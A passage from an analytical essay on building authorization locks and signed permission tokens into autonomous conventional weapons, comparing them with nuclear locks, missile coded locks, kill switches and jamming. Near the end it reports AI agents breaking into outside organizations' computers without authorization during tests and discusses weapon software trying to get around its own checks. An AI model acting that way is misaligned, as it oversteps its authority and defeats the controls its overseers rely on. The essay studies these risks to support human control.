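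On the military side, Blycha and colleagues illustrate their plan with a fictional exercise in which a search and rescue drone flies through mountains. Before launch, headquarters sends four rules to a chip in the drone. The chip checks each maneuver against these rules and blocks any that breaks one, with or without a radio link. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records, and headquarters checks them against two further rules. A revocation also can't reach the drone until the link returns. The exercise does not test the design, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Oktenli's essay argues for a requirement but describes no particular system.

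These works describe no fielded weapon that checks a signed token of this kind before each attack. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the works do not survey weapons in service and armed forces have reasons to keep such controls secret. Weapons may also enforce limits on area or time without signed tokens.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest known version dates from 25 January 2023. As Blycha and colleagues summarize it, the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must leave the people who command and operate it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not fix one level for all weapons or require a person to approve every attack. It also calls for testing to ensure that a weapon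 completes its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions and, if it cannot, stops or prompts the operator for further input.

The box and the six-hour limit in the invented token would be one way to meet that requirement. The directive does not prescribe signed tokens, however, and Oktenli complains that the policy states what must be true without providing a mechanism to make it true. A unit could comply through training, careful design and ordinary software limits. A token would not be enough for compliance either, since two officers could sign a permission so broad that it left almost no room for human judgment.

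The directive's text may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. Blycha and colleagues report no public evidence of whether it did so. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, so they could dispute whether a rule requiring tokens for such weapons applied to a given drone.

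The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use more autonomous systems. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a memorandum of 30 September 2026 set a path toward a military command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. The office in charge will also test a new purchasing process. A day later, the Army issued guidance calling for faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including weapons, by fiscal year 2028. An enforcement point is easier to include in a new weapon than to add to one already in service, as engineers found when they converted the Jupiter warheads in 1962.

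## Where conventional autonomous forces differ from nuclear weapons

Coded locks for conventional weapons are an old idea, but few results are known. Most of the proposals concern weapons that a thief could carry away, and they ran into problems that would also affect an authorization token for a drone.

### Coded locks for portable missiles

In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan groups fighting the Soviet army several hundred Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, also called man-portable air defence systems (MANPADS). After the war it offered $100,000 or more for each missile and recovered only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015). In 2011 anti-government forces in Libya looted the largest stock of MANPADS held by any country that did not make them. Governments feared that terrorists would fire them at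 airliners.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export rules, had already agreed to put launch controls into newly designed missiles as the technology became available, provided the controls did not make the missiles less effective for their lawful users. This condition raised the always/never dilemma again and gave reluctant manufacturers a reason to wait.

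Small Arms Survey, a research organization, modeled a missile control on the permissive action link. One part of the control would be inside the missile and the other in a separate device that the soldier connected to it. The device would send encrypted data that the missile needed to hit anything, such as the settings for its steering surfaces. A thief who bypassed a simple on-off switch would still have a missile that could not steer. Bellovin had considered a similar arrangement for warheads.

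Speed was a harder problem. A Stinger's battery lasts 45 seconds once started, and operators train to activate the missile, track the target and fire within 10 seconds. A satellite navigation receiver fresh from storage needs about 15 minutes to find its position. If the missile had to confirm its location before firing, the aircraft would be gone long before the missile was ready.

The proposed workaround was to check only the date, which the receiver can get from a satellite in less than a millisecond. The missile would stop working after a stored expiry date, and a maintenance unit in the field would check the location and renew the date every few days. Soldiers already do something similar with a Stinger accessory that helps distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Its codes last only a few days, and headquarters has to reload them. But the Stinger can fire without the accessory,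 so engineers would have to redesign the launcher to depend on it.

A simpler option was a battery that stopped working after one to five years. But militants had already made old missiles work again with improvised power supplies, so the launcher would also need to reject any battery but its own.

Small Arms Survey thought the policy questions might be harder than the engineering. If a soldier repeatedly enters the wrong code, the missile could destroy itself, which would waste an expensive weapon over a mistake, or stay intact, which would let a thief keep trying. Countries that import missiles would also ask whether they would receive the equipment for renewing permission to use them. Someone could steal that equipment along with the missiles, but if the exporter kept it, the exporter could disarm its customer by declining to renew the permission.

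In 2015 Small Arms Survey found no sign that any portable anti-aircraft missile had a secure control of this kind, but at least one model already had a code. Poland later confirmed that its Grom missiles, including those it sold to Georgia in 2007, had individual starting codes. The confirmation appeared in a footnote to arms-tracing group Conflict Armament Research's study of weapons in eastern Ukraine. TWZ's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* describes this as apparently the first confirmed case.

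The Georgian missiles also provide a small test of the idea. Georgian troops abandoned some of them on the battlefield during the 2008 war with Russia, and Russian forces may have picked them up. Ukrainian authorities later recovered two Grom launch tubes and a launcher grip after a battle in the Donbass in 2014 or 2015. One tube was empty with its battery unit attached, which suggests that someone had fired it. Whoever fired it may have bypassed the code or known it, and no public evidence shows which. TWZ also mentions reports of controls on a newer Polish missile and of similar CIA work, but nobody has confirmed that those controls entered service.

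### Zittrain's case for kill switches

In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and took three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including tanks and helicopters. The United States then began bombing weapons it had provided. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed that such equipment expire unless it received a signed renewal signal from a satellite. Renewal would be routine unless someone had stolen the weapon. He cited permissive action links as evidence that the technology worked.

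Zittrain considered several possible holders of the switch. The government that bought the weapons could hold it, which would have let Iraq disable the tanks it lost. The supplier could hold it, but he expected that many buyers would then go elsewhere. The United Nations Security Council could also hold it, but he thought vetoes would usually prevent its use.

He raised several objections himself. A switch might fail when its owner needed it, or an enemy might hack it and disable working weapons. Tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle, so armies have accepted the risk of theft. Governments might also send more weapons abroad because they trusted the switches, which would leave the world worse off if thieves learned to bypass them. The coded locks in Europe had a similar effect if Bellovin is right that generals accepted them so they could station weapons closer to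 the front.

Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* also objected to Zittrain that phone kill switches rely on networks that battlefields usually lack. He answered that some military hardware, such as remotely piloted drones, already depends on a link to a distant base. That is a good answer for those drones, but not for a tank whose crew can fight without any link.

A longer expiry period helps a weapon's lawful owner withstand jamming, but it also gives a thief more time to use the weapon. If a weapon works for 30 days after its last renewal, its owner can fight through 30 days of jamming, and a thief can use it for up to 30 days. A period of one day would restrict the thief much more, but an enemy who blocked the renewal signal for a day could then disable a whole army's tanks.

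### Disputes over remote control

Buyers' fear that a foreign government could disable their weapons became a public dispute in 2025, after the United States suddenly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reported that Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Pentagon and the manufacturer have repeatedly denied that such a mechanism exists, and a British defence minister told Parliament that British forces need no third party's permission to use their equipment, according to UK Defence Journal.

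An exporter can restrain a buyer without an off switch. F-35 operators depend on American-run systems for spare parts, software updates and the files that describe enemy air defences, so the aircraft would gradually become less effective if the United States withdrew that support. In February 2026, Dutch state secretary Gijs Tuinman claimed that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*. He gave no sign that anyone had tried it.

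A more serious case began on the night of 13 October 2026. Ukraine uses Starshield, a military satellite service that SpaceX operates and the US government pays for, to fly many of its drones. Terminals on drones flying faster than about 160 km/h lost their connection, and the drones drifted until they crashed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. A Ukrainian communications specialist said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Ukrainian forces had received no warning.

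On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that the service worked again at speeds above 400 km/h (The Indian Express, *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability*, 2026). Mint later reported that the speed limit had returned over Russian-occupied territory in the first week of November and was still in place.

Nobody has admitted making the decision. President Zelenskyy blamed American officials, while CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* reported that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, was behind it. Musk and President Trump denied responsibility. A technical fault is unlikely. Centrum.cz's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026) reported that terminals stayed connected at 180 km/h in the European Union but lost their connection at 161 km/h inside Ukraine. A group of senators has asked the Pentagon's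 inspector general to investigate.

The speed limit affected the communications link, not the drones' weapons, but it had much the same effect as a lock whose key belonged to someone else. A signed revocation would at least have shown which key was used to issue the order, though not who had pressured the person using it.

These cases help explain why most conventional arms remain unlocked. The United States could put locks on warheads in Europe because it owned them and kept its own soldiers beside them. An importer owns the missiles it buys and has little reason to pay for a device that may fail in battle or that the seller may control. The public would benefit if fewer terrorists had working missiles, but it is not a party to the sale. An army that puts tokens on its own drones avoids the conflict with a foreign seller if it also controls the keys and any network that renews them.

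### Pre-delegation in cyber operations

Feaver and Geers wrote about nuclear pre-delegation to ask whether it could guide the defence of computer networks. They compared nuclear and cyber attacks because both can arrive quickly and by surprise, and both involve technology that few political leaders understand well. Hostile code can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence, so the nearest cyber counterpart of Eisenhower's instructions might be an automated response that leaders approve in advance, which is close to what a token would authorize.

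They advised caution for two reasons. A ballistic missile reveals where it came from, but hackers work through other people's computers, and most investigations end at an abandoned machine. Cyber attacks also do much less harm than nuclear ones, and their effects are often temporary, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of giving permission in advance.

Feaver and Geers therefore expected cyber pre-delegation to cover mainly defence. A network's defenders can discard hostile traffic without knowing who sent it. If they strike back at the source computer, they may shut down a machine that a hospital depends on.

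An interceptor drone has part of this advantage. It must recognize an attack drone heading for a power station, but it does not have to identify which government launched it, while a weapon sent to destroy the launch site must identify whose site it is. But an interceptor that hits the wrong aircraft may kill everyone aboard, whereas a firewall that discards the wrong message usually causes only a delay. A defensive purpose alone therefore does not justify giving an interceptor as much freedom as a firewall.

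The comparison also suggests that advance permission for autonomous forces would spread to many officers. Eisenhower wanted six or seven commanders to read his instructions, while an army with thousands of drones might have hundreds of officers signing tokens. Feaver and Geers expected cyber authority to go further down the chain of command than nuclear authority had, and on looser terms, because nobody can list the possible attacks in advance. They also warned that technology changes so fast that today's rules may soon be unsuitable.

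### Approvals as daily work

The United States has prepared for nuclear war but has not used a nuclear weapon in war since it dropped two bombs on Japan. Its coded locks are on weapons that stay in storage or on alert, so changing the codes at a missile base can take a full day without affecting a battle. Conventional forces fire and replace their weapons throughout a war, so a similar delay could affect the fighting.

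Suppose a force has 200 drones that each fly five missions a day, and every mission needs its own token. If two officers each spend two minutes reading each of the 1,000 daily tokens, the reading takes about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. The officers would soon look for shortcuts, such as signing batches without reading them or writing one token broad enough to cover a week. The signatures would still be valid, but nobody would have thought about the permission. Minuteman crews had the enable code in their launch centers, so the code similarly remained in place as a control without restraining them.

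Officers could reduce the work by approving templates in advance, with the target class and other difficult fields filled in, and changing only the time and place each day. They would then have more time to examine each template, but a mistake in one would affect every mission that used it.

Daily use also provides evidence of reliability that nuclear locks lack. If an enforcement point made 30,000 checks in a month without an error, engineers could be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate under those conditions was below 1 in 10,000. Nobody can collect such evidence about unlocking nuclear weapons in a war. Soldiers would also notice within days if the check blocked proper attacks, and engineers could correct it. However, this evidence is limited because it comes from ordinary days, and an enemy may save a new method of deception for an important attack.

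### The cost of a blocked shot

A lock that wrongly blocks a nuclear launch does harm only if a president orders a launch. In a conventional war, wrongly blocking an autonomous force could lead to the loss of a drone or a building on any day.

How strict a check should be depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed attack is proper, *L* the loss from blocking a proper attack, and *H* the harm from allowing an improper one. Allowing the attack is better on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or

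*p* > *H*/(*H* + *L*).

If firing an improper shot does twice as much harm as blocking a proper one, the check should allow attacks that are more than 67 percent likely to be proper. If it does 100 times as much harm, as it might near an airport, the threshold rises to 99 percent. A single fixed threshold would therefore be wrong for most missions.

Nuclear planners faced enormous losses either way: Strategic Air Command feared that a blocked retaliation would make deterrence worthless, and its critics feared an unauthorized launch. But the need to launch might never arise, so a lock could stay in place for decades without wrongly blocking a weapon. Conventional forces fire often in a war, so their soldiers would repeatedly suffer the consequences of wrongly blocked shots.

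The Starshield limit gives some idea of the harm such restrictions can do. Centrum.cz reports that one Ukrainian unit carried out no operations for three days, and notes that an interceptor held to 160 km/h cannot catch the jet-powered Shahed, a Russian attack drone that flies at about 450 km/h. Mint cautions that Ukraine may have exaggerated the danger to its air defences for political effect, and nobody has publicly established how many deaths the restrictions caused.

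This difference is a reason for looser locks on defensive weapons. Feaver and Geers made the same argument about nuclear air defence missiles, which were useful only for a short time and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, putting less pressure on the enemy to escalate. The difference is not a reason to remove the locks, because an improper conventional attack can still kill civilians or widen a war, and a faulty autonomous weapon may repeat its mistake before anyone notices.

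Frequent wrong refusals could also lead the people who use the weapons to disconnect the check. The services opposed nuclear locks in 1961 partly because they feared that a lock might fail in wartime. A drone unit would experience such failures firsthand. If it lost a few battles because of them, its technicians would have a reason to disconnect the check, and they could do so in their own workshop.

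### Jammed links

Wiesner answered worries about readiness by arguing that a unit waiting for an order must already have a communications link, and the same link can carry the enable code. But commanders often send autonomous weapons because they expect to lose contact with them. A token that the weapon carries from the start avoids this problem, but it cannot reflect later changes in the situation.

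Eisenhower's instructions gave commanders more authority when they lost contact with Washington. This made some sense while complete silence was rare, because silence was then some evidence of a large attack. In modern war, jamming is routine. If an enemy cuts a drone's links on half of all days, losing contact is almost no evidence of a large attack. A drone that gained authority whenever it lost contact would also let the enemy decide when it gained that authority.

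In *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), Bell, an American colonel, would permit limited autonomous responses when communications fail, but only under strict conditions programmed in advance. The interceptors' six-hour token works this way.

Other kinds of interference can make the token's conditions impossible to check. If an interceptor loses satellite navigation, its enforcement point can no longer determine whether a target is inside the permitted area. Under the Pentagon's directive, the interceptor should stop or request further input. A newer testing manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, calls for testing autonomous systems under electronic attack and after partial failures. Neither document explains how a weapon should regain a permission once the interference seems to have ended.

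### Restoring a lost permission

Burak Oktenli proposes a rule for this in another essay for the Modern War Institute. He describes a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. Its link fails, its navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so it correctly stops attacking. Then it receives one clean position reading. If the software restores full permission to attack as soon as that reading crosses a threshold, an enemy who can produce a few seconds of good-looking readings can decide when the weapon may fire.

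Oktenli's rule is to narrow a weapon's permissions immediately and restore them slowly. Before a mission, designers and commanders would list the evidence required for each kind of action. An attack might require reliable navigation and an identified target, while flying home might require much less. If any of this evidence failed, the weapon would immediately lose permission for the actions that required it. It would regain permission only after the evidence had stayed good for some time, an independent sensor had confirmed it, or an operator had given new approval.

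Thermostats use the same principle. A heater that switched on and off at exactly 20 degrees would keep switching around that temperature, so the thermostat turns it on at a slightly lower temperature than it turns it off. Oktenli wants to use a similar gap to keep a weapon from switching back and forth between permission and refusal.

He would also tie the restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so the permission would lapse if the target track or the software version changed before the weapon fired. Finally, testers would record what the weapon was permitted to do from moment to moment during an attack on its sensors, and check whether short pulses of interference could make it regain permission too early.

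One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and create a sanctuary where the weapons cannot attack. Oktenli answers that the enemy is already attacking navigation and sensors, so a weapon left with full authority would be firing on bad information. He would design the weapon to keep some useful functions despite the interference. It might still follow a target, relay data or return to a safe area, and it might keep permission to attack certain classes of target that several independent onboard sensors could confirm.

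This answer reduces the sanctuary but does not remove it, because a target that the weapon can attack only with reliable satellite navigation is still safe while the jammer works. Slow restoration also makes brief interference more effective. Suppose a jammer sends a one-second pulse every *T* seconds, and the weapon needs *r* seconds of clean signal before it regains permission. The weapon then has permission for a fraction (*T* − 1 − *r*)/*T* of the time, or none if that number is negative.

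| Clean signal needed | Time with permission, one pulse a minute | Time with permission, one pulse every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% |
| 10 seconds | 82% | 45% |
| 30 seconds | 48% | 0% |

Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. With a 30-second delay, an enemy could keep the weapon from attacking by transmitting only 5 percent of the time. If there were no delay, the enemy could hardly suppress the weapon but might trick it into firing. A second, independent navigation method would help with both problems because it could confirm the position without a long wait.

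Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for every weapon. A short-range defensive system facing a mass attack would need a different rule from a munition circling near civilians. The essay reports no trials, so nobody yet knows how much effectiveness a real weapon would lose.

Under the nuclear instructions, a general could do less once the link returned, so he had a reason to doubt it if he wanted to keep his authority. Oktenli's rule instead lets the weapon do more when a signal returns, which gives the enemy a reason to fake that signal.

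### Capture in large numbers

The loss of one nuclear weapon would start an urgent search, whereas armies expect to lose drones, and many crash where the enemy can collect them.

An enemy that captures many drones can break some while learning how they work. If each captured drone gives the enemy's engineers a 1 percent chance of finding a way past the enforcement point, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 percent after one capture, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. A method that works on one drone will probably work on others of the same design.

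Small Arms Survey lists ways to make tampering harder, including hard resin around the electronics, parts that crumble when someone opens them incorrectly, and software that erases itself. It also quotes a sceptic who expects people who obtain such weapons to quickly find a way around the chips and switches. A warhead can carry elaborate protection because it is rare and expensive. On a cheap drone, the same protection might cost more than the drone itself and add too much weight.

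A captured drone is much less useful to an enemy than a captured warhead. Whatever the lock does, the captor can remove the explosive and build another weapon. The drone's token also expires within hours. It is more important to prevent the enemy from using a captured drone to help command those still flying. Public-key signatures do this well. If drones need their own secrets, each drone should have a different one, just as Poland's missiles reportedly had different starting codes.

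### A weapon that chooses its target

People choose a nuclear warhead's target before they launch it, and the warhead does not select another after a proper order has opened its lock. An autonomous weapon may still have to find its own target after it has been properly authorized, so its lock must check much more than whether someone authorized an attack.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats human control over autonomous weapons as a series of decisions. Engineers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can limit where and for how long it operates and what kinds of target it may attack. Operators watch the weapon and can stop an attack, but they may have the least control, because it can act faster than they can follow and long periods of watching dull their attention. A token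 that records the commander's decision does not show whether the engineers trained the weapon on unrepresentative images, and testing cannot predict everything the weapon will do against an enemy who adapts.

The nuclear record offers some guidance on choosing targets, because Eisenhower's commanders also had to decide, within written limits, which forces to strike. Pre-delegation is therefore a closer precedent for target selection than the permissive action link. Unlike an autonomous force, however, a general could consider the purpose of those limits as well as their wording.

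Bell's history of submarine warfare shows another limit of written permissions. Before the First World War, naval rules required a warship to stop a merchant vessel and protect its crew before sinking it. Surfacing to do this left German submarines vulnerable, and in 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning. The sinking of the liner *Lusitania* killed more than 1,100 civilians. Between the wars, the United States supported efforts to restore the old rules, but it then waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

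Governments dropped these limits as a matter of policy, and no crew had to disobey orders. A token would not have stopped them, because the authorities who widened the rules would also have signed tokens to match. But someone would have had to sign again when the token expired, and its log would have recorded when the target class changed.

### A weapon that may act outside its limits

A nuclear lock only has to restrain people, because the warhead behind it cannot try to bypass it. The software in an autonomous weapon selects actions, some of which may be outside its permission. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' computers without authorization during tests.

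This makes the AI more like a missile crew than a warhead, so it should have no access to the signing keys, the firing circuit or the means of changing the enforcement point's software.

The risk varies greatly with what a system can do. Bell limits his analysis to "narrow" AI, which performs a specific military task within clear parameters. A program that only classifies aircraft and steers an interceptor cannot search a network for passwords, and the most common danger is a mistake. An agent that plans missions, writes code and sends messages to other machines has many more ways to get around a check. The case for strict separation is strongest for such agents, but even the simple program needs a check on its mistakes.

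Adding a second AI to approve the first one's decisions would not reproduce the two-person rule. Two officers may notice different things, and one may refuse, but two copies of the same model given the same false information are likely to make the same mistake. So are the copies in the rest of the fleet's drones.
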